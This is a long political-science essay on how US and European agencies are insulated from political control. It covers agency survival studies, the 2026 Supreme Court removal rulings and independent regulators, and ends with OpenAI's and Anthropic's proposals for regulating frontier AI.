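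It's hard to say how much the Democrats' particular design mattered. The Senate's 60-vote rule would have made an ordinary agency difficult to abolish too. A commission would probably have kept its removal protection after 2020, because *Seila Law* depended on the bureau having a single head. But a commission might not have fared better in 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026) notes that Trump fired both Democrats on the three-member board that oversees credit unions, although each had several years left in their term. The bureau also attracted unusually fierce opposition, partly because it was so independent. An agency with fewer enemies might have kept more of the same protections.

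Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Sheppard's *A Blue Wave Reshapes The Consumer Finance Landscape* (2026) predicts that they may try to restore or strengthen the bureau. They can hold hearings from January, but they cannot use the bureau's budget to bargain because their predecessors exempted it from yearly appropriations. Raising the funding cap again would take Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so the veto points that saved the bureau from abolition now protect the cut in its funding. National Law Review's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But the Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the bureau could regain its former standing in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

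## Does insulation survive a change of power?

The survival of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can't show whether insulation usually lasts, and both theories depend on it lasting. In Moe's theory, the winners make a bad trade if their opponents can simply remove the protection. In the deck-stacking theory, legislators and the president accept each other's promises only because none of them can easily rewrite the rules later. Lewis (2004) pointed out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that scholars on both sides had assumed that insulation lasts but had not tested it.

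### Do insulated agencies live longer?

Lewis used the government's official manual to list 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and counted 250 of them (59%) as terminated by the end of 1997. An agency counted as terminated if it closed or changed substantially, but not if it only got a new name or moved to another department. Its work almost always continued somewhere else, so Lewis was measuring how long an agency's design lasts. Some terminations left an agency's supporters with something stronger. For example, the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four weaker narcotics agencies, and all four counted as terminated.

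He then estimated how five insulating features affected an agency's lifetime, using a method that accounts for agencies still operating when the data end. He controlled for an agency's size and function, whether it was temporary, and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it was created. The table shows his estimates for four of the features as multiples of an agency's typical lifetime.

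| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created it by statute | 42% | 1.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 14% | 1.5 |
| Limit on members from one party | 5% | 3.2 |

The fifth feature was exemption from presidential reorganisation plans, which for much of this period took effect unless Congress stopped them. Exempt agencies lasted longest, but only one of them ended, so Lewis warned that the estimate may be too high.

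Being a commission, on the other hand, halved an agency's typical lifetime. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because they are slow and inefficient. The other features more than make up for this. Taken together, his estimates imply that a regulatory commission created by statute has about a 26% chance of lasting fifty years if it has neither fixed terms nor party balance, and about a 69% chance if it has both.

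Some of these results are firmer than others. The fixed-term result would fail the usual two-tailed test of statistical significance. The budget-review result is based on a mixed group of agencies. Most of the exempt agencies Lewis lists were government corporations such as Amtrak, several others belonged to Congress or the courts, and only seven had the exemption written into their own statutes.

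An agency's risk of ending in a given year was 65% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about 60% higher when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, as one would expect if veto points protect agencies. A change of party in the House had no clear effect.

Lewis thinks veto points are only part of the explanation. He argues that Congress is also less inclined to abolish an agency that presidents can't easily direct, because the agency's policies stay closer to what the middle member of Congress wants. That member's position moves slowly, while a new president can bring a sharp change. As evidence, he notes that agencies with party-balance rules last longer, even though such rules do little to make abolition harder. But he had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that insulated agencies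 stayed closer to what Congress wanted.

As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways because transport "should be no political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and supported a new department that he could direct.

### When are agencies most at risk?

The economist Anthony Downs, writing in the 1960s, thought that agencies become safer with age because they gather clients who will defend them. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, observed that theories of deliberate design instead imply that an agency is safest just after its founding, while the coalition that built it is still in power, and becomes less safe as that coalition breaks up.

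In a third proposed pattern, politicians wait until they have learned enough about a new agency before deciding whether to close it. They don't know at first whether it will be competent or faithful, and they learn mostly from rare events, usually bad ones. They wait because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse.

Suppose a sound agency has a public disaster once every ten years on average and an unsound one has a disaster every two years. A politician starts out thinking that the River Board is equally likely to be either. One disaster in the first two years raises the chance that it is unsound to 69%, and a second in the same period raises it to 92%. Five years without a disaster would instead lower it to 12%. Few agencies would close at the beginning, when politicians know little, or late, when most of the unsound ones have closed and the survivors have earned some trust.

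Carpenter and Lewis tested this on the same set of agencies. The yearly risk of termination rose at first, peaked about five years after an agency's creation and then fell. Agencies were also safer when the government ran large deficits. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, because the staff need severance pay and another agency usually has to take over the work, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money.

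This pattern contradicts Downs and the simple version of the design theories, but it doesn't prove that politicians were learning. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that the risk could also rise as the founding coalition dissolves and then fall as the agency gains new supporters. Five years is long enough to include at least one presidential election, so political uncertainty could help produce the same peak.

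Individual cases support both explanations. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis exposed its failures. In 1995, soon after Republicans won control, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science. Republicans presented the closure as a way to save money, but many of them also thought the office had gone beyond its original job. Because the office belonged to Congress, presidents had no say over its budget requests, but that did not protect it from a new majority in Congress.

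### Agencies that survive with a different policy

The Consumer Product Safety Commission survived the cuts of the 1980s by Lewis's measure, but its founders would not have considered that a success. A new government can reverse an agency's policy without changing its statute by appointing new leaders, cutting its budget, leaving seats empty or declining to enforce its rules.

Fixed terms for members of the National Labor Relations Board delayed new presidents' control but didn't keep its founders' policy in place for long. Presidents gained control of the board through appointments in about two years on average, according to a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that Lewis cites.

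A better test of insulation would track what agencies do. The political scientists Sarah Anderson and Matthew Potoski take this approach, using federal spending to examine whether agency structure matters. Spending is easier to compare across agencies than rules or inspections, but it is a poor guide to what regulators do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, affects companies mainly through rules and lawsuits, and a new majority could stop suing them without changing the agency's spending much.

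### Trump v. Slaughter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He chose a new chair on his first day, as the law allowed. The former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, the kinds of grounds the statute required.

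Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority on the Federal Trade Commission once the Senate confirmed someone to Khan's seat, so Trump didn't need to fire Slaughter and Bedoya to get one. Firing them removed the minority, whose members could have published dissents and warned Congress about what the majority was doing.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same agency. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC member appointed by President Hoover, two years into a seven-year term. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier, it had held that a president may remove officials who exercise executive power, but it now said that the FTC exercised none and only helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging cases. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements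 Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many other commissions after that decision, assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that other officials exercise it only as his assistants, and that he can't be responsible for assistants he can't dismiss. Roberts cited the First Congress, which treated removal as the president's power when it created the first departments in 1789. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and the majority considered all three powers executive.

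The majority overruled what remained of the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*, except that Congress may still protect the members of a body that exercises no executive power, such as one that only investigates and reports.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service, she argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal of this kind, that early writers disagreed about it, and that the ruling upset a practice dating to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. She also predicted chaos in the lower courts because the majority had left so much undecided. The National Law Review reports that her dissent listed other agencies whose protections are now in doubt. It also reports that the five-seat FTC had only two members left, both from the president's party.

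### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day, reached the opposite result. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' for-cause protection by five votes to four. The justices let Cook stay in office while her case continued. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that accepting the government's arguments would turn this protection into "at-will employment".

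The *Slaughter* opinion treats the Federal Reserve differently on historical grounds. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and both influenced monetary policy without being fully under presidential control. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve may follow in this tradition. Justice Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not the part that set the Federal Reserve aside. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep it.

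Cook's term runs until 2038, according to *A President Unbound*, so her seat could stay protected from presidents through three more presidential elections. But the Court didn't define "cause". Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that Trump could try again to dismiss a governor, and one appointment could change the five-justice majority.

### A bargain with half of it missing

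Moe and Lewis both saw new legislation as the main threat to a protection written into law, and de Figueiredo's main model left out that threat. None of them allowed for a court striking down such a protection. McCubbins and colleagues came closer, since their air pollution case centered on a court that changed what the agency had to do. In *Slaughter*, however, the justices removed a protection that Congress had given the agency.

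The Court usually strikes out an invalid removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force, so the FTC keeps its powers. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but asked whether Congress would have given such agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also thought Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take that power back.

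Suppose Congress valued a strong independent commission at 10, no commission at 5, and a strong commission under the president's control at 2. It would create the independent commission. The ruling then leaves it with the commission it valued at 2, which it would never have chosen over having none. To abolish that commission, Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

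Slaughter's lawyers argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed these agencies. The majority replied that this was "precisely the problem", because Congress had no right to the power it had taken. So even if a coalition bargains carefully over an agency's design, the courts might not count that bargain as a reason to uphold the design.

The coalition of 1914 may still have chosen well. The FTC's removal clause remained law for more than a century, and presidents had good reason to respect it for ninety years after 1935. The lesson matters more for coalitions designing agencies now, which have to ask who will appoint the judges as well as who will win the next election. McNollgast made a similar point about 1946, when Democrats accepted court review partly because Roosevelt had appointed so many judges, but they applied it to judges enforcing a bargain rather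 than cancelling part of it.

### Which devices are left?

*Slaughter* concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning probably covers most commissions that make rules, judge cases or bring lawsuits. The decision doesn't directly affect most of the other devices, though some of them depended on leaders the president couldn't fire.

| Device | Legal position after June 2026 | What a hostile president can still do |
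|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection on regulatory commissions | Void at the FTC, probably void at most others | Dismiss members at will |
| For-cause protection at the Federal Reserve | Valid, but "cause" has no clear definition | Look for a better-supported reason |
| Civil-service protection | In doubt | Ask the courts to extend *Slaughter* |
| Fixed terms and party balance | Not at issue in the case | Dismiss the minority and leave its seats empty |
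| Quorum and supermajority rules | Intact | Let the agency sit idle |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | Intact | Appoint a head who asks for little money |
| Statutory duties, deadlines and procedures | Intact | Delay until a court steps in |
| Court review and private suits | Intact | Defend the agency's rules badly |

Congress could still write supermajority rules for more commissions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, but their effect would depend on the wording. If the law required four votes on a five-seat commission and no party could hold more than three seats, firing the minority would leave the president's allies unable to act. If it required two-thirds of the members then in office, firing the minority would let those allies act alone. Even the stricter rule would not stop a president who wants the agency to be idle, because it can only block action.

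Duties and procedures look like the safest devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. A duty stays in the law even if a president replaces the official who must carry it out. The September 2026 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, three months after *Slaughter*, applied this principle.

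Duties need someone to enforce them, so private suits are more valuable than before. *Slaughter* does not restrict these suits, but opponents may use its reasoning against them. The majority treated the choice to sue on behalf of the United States as a core executive power. A company facing a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act could argue that Congress has given part of this power to private groups. The groups would answer that they sue in their own names.

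Civil-service protection is the largest open question. The Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* may affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants and the administrative law judges who hear agencies' cases. The Court's support for protecting lower officials rests largely on nineteenth-century decisions, and the majority didn't say whether those decisions still hold. If a new president could fire professionals and career officials too, there would be much less value in hiring them, as Moe's winners do, or in passing powers to them, as outgoing appointees do.

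## Why do parliamentary governments create independent regulators?

If a court strikes down the protection of an American agency's leaders against dismissal, the agency can still keep its powers, because a bill to repeal them must get past two chambers and a president. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer obstacles. Moe and Caldwell (1994) compared the two kinds of system in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*. In de Figueiredo's summary, they argued that American-style insulation isn't available where one majority controls lawmaking, because its successors can easily repeal whatever it writes into a statute.

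In a parliamentary country, then, the cities would put up with a clumsy River Board while they governed and gain nothing from it after losing power, so insulated agencies should be rare there.

But *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) reports that every country in Western Europe had independent regulators by the early 2000s. Most had appeared in the previous fifteen years. Governments had typically owned the telephone and electricity companies until the late 1980s. As they sold these companies and let in competitors, they set up agencies outside the ministries to regulate the new markets. Britain's regulators are on average much more independent than Switzerland's. Moe and Caldwell's argument implies the opposite, because a British government can usually change a law by itself, while a Swiss one needs the agreement of several parties.

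### Binding yourself

The usual explanation for independent regulators is credible commitment. A government makes a promise about future policy and makes it hard for itself to break, so that others will believe it.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977. A government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. Builders don't believe the announcement, because they suspect the government will protect families once they have moved in. They put up the houses, and the government builds the defences, even though it wanted to avoid both.

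Utilities have a similar problem. Suppose a company is considering a water network that would cost 100 to build, last ten years and cost 5 a year to run. Households value the water at 20 a year, and the government promises to let the company charge them 17. Over the ten years, the company would earn 170, spend 150 and make a profit of 20 (ignoring interest), and households would be 3 a year better off.

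Once the pipes are in the ground, the company can't move or sell them. It will keep supplying water at any price above 5, because stopping would increase its losses. A government with an election coming could cut the price to 6 and save households 11 a year. The company would then take in only 60 over the ten years and lose 90.

A company that expects this won't build, and households get no network. To break even on average, it needs to believe there is at least an 82% chance that the government will keep its word. If it could instead supply water with tankers it could resell for 80, it would risk only 20, and a 50% chance would be enough. Promises therefore matter most when investors spend money on things they can't take away or resell.

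The government in this example fears its own future behaviour, not an opposition party's. It can ease the company's worry by letting a regulator who doesn't have to win elections set the price. In Moe's theory, the loss of control is a drawback that a winning group accepts to keep opponents out, whereas under credible commitment it is the purpose of delegating.

The two theories also imply different choices of regulator. A group protecting its programme from opponents wants the agency staffed by its allies. A government trying to reassure investors needs someone who won't share its temptation to cut prices, so an ally may be unsuitable. Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, describes choosing a non-ally as a breach of the "ally principle", the rule that politicians delegate to people who share their preferences.

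Three other predictions are easier to check across countries.

| | If governments want to reassure investors | If governments fear their opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Utility regulators are the most independent | Regulators are most independent where parties disagree most |
| Changes of government | More changes, more independence | Independence rises with changes of government, then falls if parties return to office quickly |
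| Veto points | More veto points, less independence, because policy is already stable | More veto points, more independence, because repeal is harder |

The last row simplifies the predictions about veto points. Scholars who study central banks mostly accept the credible-commitment theory, but argue that a promise of independence is worthless if the government can easily take it back, so they expect more independence where there are more veto points. A party that fears its opponents may also need less insulation if veto points already stop those opponents from changing policy. Veto points are therefore better evidence about what makes insulation last than about why governments want it.

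### Comparing regulators across countries

In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) ran what he believed was the first systematic test, on 33 regulators in seven countries. Regulators of electricity, telecommunications and finance were more independent than regulators of food and medicines. Regulators were also less independent in countries with more veto points.

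Other parts of the theory did worse. Giandomenico Majone, the political scientist who had applied it to European regulators, expected governments with more open economies to delegate more because they can't force foreigners to invest, but openness made no difference. The need to reassure investors should also matter less where veto points already keep policy stable. Gilardi reported support for this, but his estimate was positive, which would ordinarily mean that the gap between economic and other regulators was wider, not narrower, in countries with more veto points.

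His 2005 study is larger, with 106 cases in seventeen countries and seven sectors. He scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1, using questionnaires that asked agency officials about the legal rules governing their agency. The score averages five things: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its duties to government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its regulatory powers. For example, on the length of the head's term, more than eight years scores 1 and four years scores 0.4. In 23 cases a ministry regulated the sector itself, which counts as 0. The highest score was 0.83.

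Gilardi found that, other things being equal, utility regulators scored 0.32 higher than regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment, and regulators of financial markets and competition scored 0.22 higher. One would expect this if governments care most about investors who can't get their money out. This motive doesn't explain every case, since Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator only 0.44.

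To measure political uncertainty, he multiplied how quickly a country's governments fell by how much their party make-up varied, then averaged the result from 1960 to 2000. Independence rose with this "replacement risk" and then dipped. By his estimates, a regulator in a country with a risk of about 0.39 would score roughly 0.25 higher on independence than one in Austria, which had the lowest risk (0.03), but only 0.06 higher than one in France, which had the highest (0.57).

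The dip matters because de Figueiredo's model predicts it. A party that expects to lose office but return soon would bind itself about as often as it binds its opponents. If governments only wanted to reassure investors, independence should keep increasing with turnover. But the dip is small, and it is unstable under two of the three measures of veto points that Gilardi tried. He also had only seventeen countries, so a few with frequent changes of government could produce it.

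A forty-year average can't show how worried a government was about losing power when it created a particular agency. For that, Gilardi cites his own study of when countries set up their regulators, which measured the risk of replacement year by year. Governments were more likely to create a regulator when they faced a high risk of being replaced by a party with different aims, especially if they were unlikely to return to power. So the fear Moe described seems to affect parliamentary governments, even though he and Caldwell thought insulation would do them little good.

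Countries with more veto points had regulators that were less independent. The estimated difference between the countries with the most and the fewest veto points was about 0.20. This result also depends on the measure, because the three often disagree and one shows no significant effect. Gilardi concludes that veto points substitute for independent agencies, since both keep policy stable.

A defender of Moe who accepted this and said that countries with many veto points need less insulation would undermine his account of the United States. In Moe's view, the United States has a great deal of insulation because it has many veto points.

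### Thirty-four bodies in France

Comparing agencies within one country holds national law and culture constant. Elgie and McMenamin (2004), in *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?*, compared agencies in France. They chose France partly because its tradition of strong central government makes it a hard test for theories developed in the United States.

France's highest administrative court identified 34 "independent administrative authorities", a category that dates from 1978. Some regulate electricity, telecommunications and the stock exchange. Others have little to do with investors, such as the Opinion Poll Commission, the council against doping in sport and the authority for airport noise. Elgie and McMenamin used each body's statute to score it on how its leaders take and leave office and what powers it has.

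Bodies were more independent in sectors that the government had recently opened to competition, which supports the credible commitment explanation. They were also more independent in technically complex fields, which supports the older idea that politicians delegate to experts because they lack the knowledge themselves. Political uncertainty and the number of veto points had no effect.

The absence of any effect from political uncertainty is weaker evidence against Moe than it seems. France had the most frequent changes between different kinds of government in Gilardi's data, so French parties could often expect to return to office soon and, on de Figueiredo's reasoning, had less to gain from insulation. Within one country, veto points and electoral prospects can also vary only over time, so there is little to compare among 34 bodies. And because the scores use the statutes in force when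 the bodies were scored, they may reflect later amendments instead of what the founding government wanted.

### Central banks reverse the pattern

Central banks are the standard example of credible commitment. A government promises low inflation, but just before an election it would like to cut interest rates and create jobs. If workers and companies expect this, workers will demand higher wages and companies will raise prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. An independent central bank is meant to make the promise believable.

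Some economists and political scientists have applied Moe's kind of reasoning to central banks. John Goodman argued in 1991 that politicians who expect to leave office soon will give up control of the bank to bind their successors. Alex Cukierman suggested that a governing party might use an independent bank to stop its opponents from spending freely on things it doesn't value.

Gilardi compared central banks and regulators in the same seventeen countries. Before the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro, central banks were more independent in countries with more veto points and less independent where governments were more likely to lose office to different parties. For regulators, both relationships were reversed. He suspected that utility regulators might resemble central banks, because investors' trust is important to both, but they followed the same pattern as other regulators.

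The result on turnover contradicts Goodman and Cukierman, but a 1998 study that Gilardi cites supports them. It found that central banks were more independent in countries with less stable party politics. Research has therefore not settled whether politicians use central banks against their opponents.

Research on central banks helps show whether independence lasts. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found that legal independence reduced inflation only in countries with fairly strong checks and balances. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank conceded more to politicians when the parties and legislative chambers needed to pass a new law had more similar aims, which made a threat to take away the bank's independence believable. Moe and Caldwell's worry about easy repeal was therefore justified for central banks, since an agency may give in to a threat of repeal without a vote.

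Gilardi couldn't explain why regulators differ. He suggested that countries with many veto points, such as Germany, may also have voters who especially dislike inflation. In that case, public opinion would explain their independent central banks, and veto points would have little effect.

It is also unclear whether independent regulators achieve what the theory says they are for. Investors seem to care about stable policy, since Witold Henisz found more investment in infrastructure where political institutions make policy harder to change. But LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Competition authorities may be an unfair test, because they police companies in general and don't set the prices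 that water or electricity investors worry about. The measure of independence may also have missed how independently the authorities behaved in practice. Governments may still create such agencies because they believe independence will impress investors.

### British agencies under new governments

If Moe and Caldwell are right, British agencies should be at risk of termination whenever a different party takes over. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 public bodies in Britain between 1985 and 2008. They counted an agency as terminated if it closed, merged, split or was replaced, because any of these could make outsiders doubt that the old policy would continue. By this broad definition, 420 of the agencies were terminated.

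Two researchers sorted the agencies by purpose. Some agencies regulated an activity, some made decisions that politicians shouldn't influence (such as arts grants), some gave expert advice, and some represented groups such as consumers. The researchers first classified the agencies separately, agreeing on 76% of them, and then settled the rest together.

A regulator was about half as likely to end in any given year as an agency that represented a group. The other two types also seemed safer than the representative agencies, but less clearly so. Their differences from the regulators were too uncertain to show that regulators were the safest. The study grouped all kinds of regulators together, so the result doesn't show that governments were especially careful with the ones that mattered to investors.

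More surprisingly, Greasley and Hanretty found that the left–right distance between the current government and the one that had created an agency had almost no effect on the agency's chance of ending. They placed each government on the left–right scale using the chancellor's annual budget speeches. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12% in yearly risk for a typical difference in distance. Lewis had found a much larger effect of party change in the United States, although repeal is harder there.

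The governing party changed only once during the period, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997, so the British result depends heavily on how Labour treated agencies the Conservatives had created. Greasley and Hanretty also left out executive agencies, which mainly deliver services and were never meant to be very independent. Politics still had some influence. Agencies were more likely to be abolished under right-wing governments at ordinary levels of public debt, and left-wing governments became more likely to abolish them when debt was high.

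Greasley and Hanretty suggest three explanations for the agencies' survival. British governments may not stack the deck when they create agencies, which would leave their successors with less to undo. The parties may spare each other's agencies, as in de Figueiredo's truce. Or agencies may adjust to a new government just enough to avoid trouble. If the last explanation is right, survival is weak evidence of insulation, since an agency may survive without keeping the founding government's policy.

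The Independent Television Commission acted independently of the government that created it. Margaret Thatcher's government set it up in 1990 to sell broadcasting licences, and in its first year it refused one to an existing broadcaster. Thatcher wrote to the company's chairman that she was "heartbroken" and "only too painfully aware that I was responsible for the legislation". The commission lasted until 2003, when a Labour law merged it into a larger regulator.

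### What might protect agencies where repeal is easy?

Moe and Caldwell's argument applies best to a single party with a majority in one powerful chamber. Many European governments are coalitions, and a party in the coalition can refuse to support repealing a law. Some countries also have a second chamber strong enough to block repeal. But Gilardi's results suggest that regulators are less independent where coalitions and strong second chambers are common, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these obstacles explained Europe's independent regulators.

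The argument has more support elsewhere. Before the euro, central banks were more independent in countries with strong second chambers. Jacint Jordana and David Levi-Faur found that Latin American countries with many veto points were more likely to set up independent regulators. Moe and Caldwell may therefore have identified a real condition for lasting insulation, though for some reason its absence didn't hold back European regulators.

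European Union law can also protect an agency from a national majority, because a national parliament can't repeal a treaty rule by itself. The Maastricht Treaty required countries that wanted the euro to strengthen their central banks' independence. In Gilardi's data, the link between veto points and central-bank independence disappears after the treaty, because countries with very different politics had adopted similar rules. EU law could protect utility regulators in the same way wherever it requires member states to have them. But it can't explain British telephone and gas regulators that predate any such requirement, or the regulators of Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

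The most useful reply is that closing an agency can damage a government politically. Greasley and Hanretty argue that an agency builds up a reputation for independence, which is lost if the government closes it. Investors and voters may then suspect that the government wants to break its promises.

Labour, for example, created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after scares about salmonella in eggs and "mad cow disease" had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulation. The ministry previously in charge was supposed to both protect shoppers and promote farming. In 2010 newspapers reported that the new Conservative-led coalition was considering abolishing the agency. The coalition kept it but moved two of its jobs back to ministries: food labelling, where it had opposed retailers, and checking that food is what it is sold as. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as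 beef, the government's auditors linked the scandal to these changes.

The coalition had the votes to abolish the agency, so something other than a veto point stopped it from doing so. But it still reduced the agency's influence, much as Congress did with the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A reputation also takes time to build, so it gives a new agency little protection at its first change of government, when Moe would expect the danger to be greatest. It gives no protection to an agency the public has never heard of.

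### Did governments copy each other?

Governments may also have created independent regulators because their neighbours had. Gilardi reports that the agencies spread at least partly by diffusion, meaning that one country's decision to create them made other countries more likely to do the same. A government might have learned that the model worked abroad, or it might have adopted a respectable-looking institution as a "ceremony", without much thought about whether it needed one.

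Diffusion can explain why so many regulators appeared within a few years, including in countries whose governments were in no unusual danger of losing power. It explains less well why some regulators are more independent than others. If governments had simply copied a model, they would have had no obvious reason to give utility regulators so much more freedom than food regulators, unless they also copied that difference.

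Copying makes the other evidence less reliable too. If Belgium followed France and the Netherlands followed Belgium, the three countries don't provide three separate tests of why governments delegate. Gilardi's sample of 106 regulators therefore provides less evidence than 106 independent cases would. His statistical methods account for similarities among agencies in the same country, but not for one country imitating another.

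### When both motives fit

Even reliable data might not separate the two motives, because an election is one of the main ways that a promise to investors gets broken. When the Conservative government sold Britain's regional electricity companies, it had to reassure buyers about both itself and a future Labour government. Buyers who feared Labour would offer less. A minister would therefore want a regulator that Labour couldn't easily direct, whether he cared only about the sale price or only about limiting Labour's control over the industry. The political scientist Steven Vogel, whom Gilardi quotes, concluded that Thatcher's officials did want to limit Labour's control when they set up the telephone regulator.

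Gilardi's finding on utilities also fits both interpretations. He treats it as evidence for credible commitment, because pipes and cables are expensive and can't be moved. But British parties also disagreed sharply about whether the state should own these industries, so a government that feared its opponents would have wanted strong protection there too. His data measure how often governments changed in each country, but not how much the parties disagreed in each sector.

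Governments that feel secure in office provide a cleaner test of Moe's theory against credible commitment, because they have little reason to bind their opponents but investors or voters may still distrust them. Labour had just won a very large majority when it began work on the Food Standards Agency, so it had little reason to fear an early return of the Conservatives. Farmers and supermarkets, however, were losing sales because shoppers no longer believed what ministers told them about food. Credible commitment therefore explains this agency better than Moe's theory does. But Labour needed to convince shoppers rather than investors, and in Gilardi's comparison food safety is one of the fields where governments should have needed credibility least.

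## What kind of regulator do frontier AI companies ask for?

A company about to build a water network wants a regulator that ministers can't easily pressure. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar reason to care who regulates them, because they spend billions of dollars on data centres and training before they know what rules will apply. They also know more than almost anyone in government about the risks a regulator would look for. Several have published designs for such a regulator.

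OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at first asked for a powerful regulator. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The same month, he and two colleagues wrote that the most advanced projects would eventually need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

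### OpenAI's test without a veto

By 2026 OpenAI had dropped the licence. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

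That last rule would make CAISI's budget very important. OpenAI wants Congress to make the office permanent and fund it adequately, but a later Congress could cut the funding, as Congress did with the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the 1980s. With half its staff, CAISI would miss more deadlines, and each missed deadline would let a company release a model that the government had not finished testing.

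The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked much of OpenAI's plan but asked what would happen if a test came back "flashing red". He expected security officials to step in whether or not the law allowed it. Dean Ball, a policy writer he quotes, thought a civilian office running mostly unclassified tests was the right way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system.

OpenAI asked for more in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules before Congress adjourned. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but didn't say who would give the order. OpenAI later backed one part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, under which an independent organisation would have to find that a company's safety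 protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate, although the June blueprint had already proposed yearly audits.

OpenAI wants a federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Until Congress passes one, it wants states to copy each other, which it calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asks states to require published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts.

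### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for regulatory authority "with teeth" and for safeguards against misuse of that authority. Anthropic (2026) published the details in June in its Advanced AI Framework, which would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and that annually either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

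Each company would also hire at least one outside evaluator and give it access to its best models and its unredacted risk reports. A government agency could act if

- the company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation,
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
- the company or the evaluator found that models in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

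The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists several ways to restrain the agency and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. One option would require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. Another, "cabined discretion", would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

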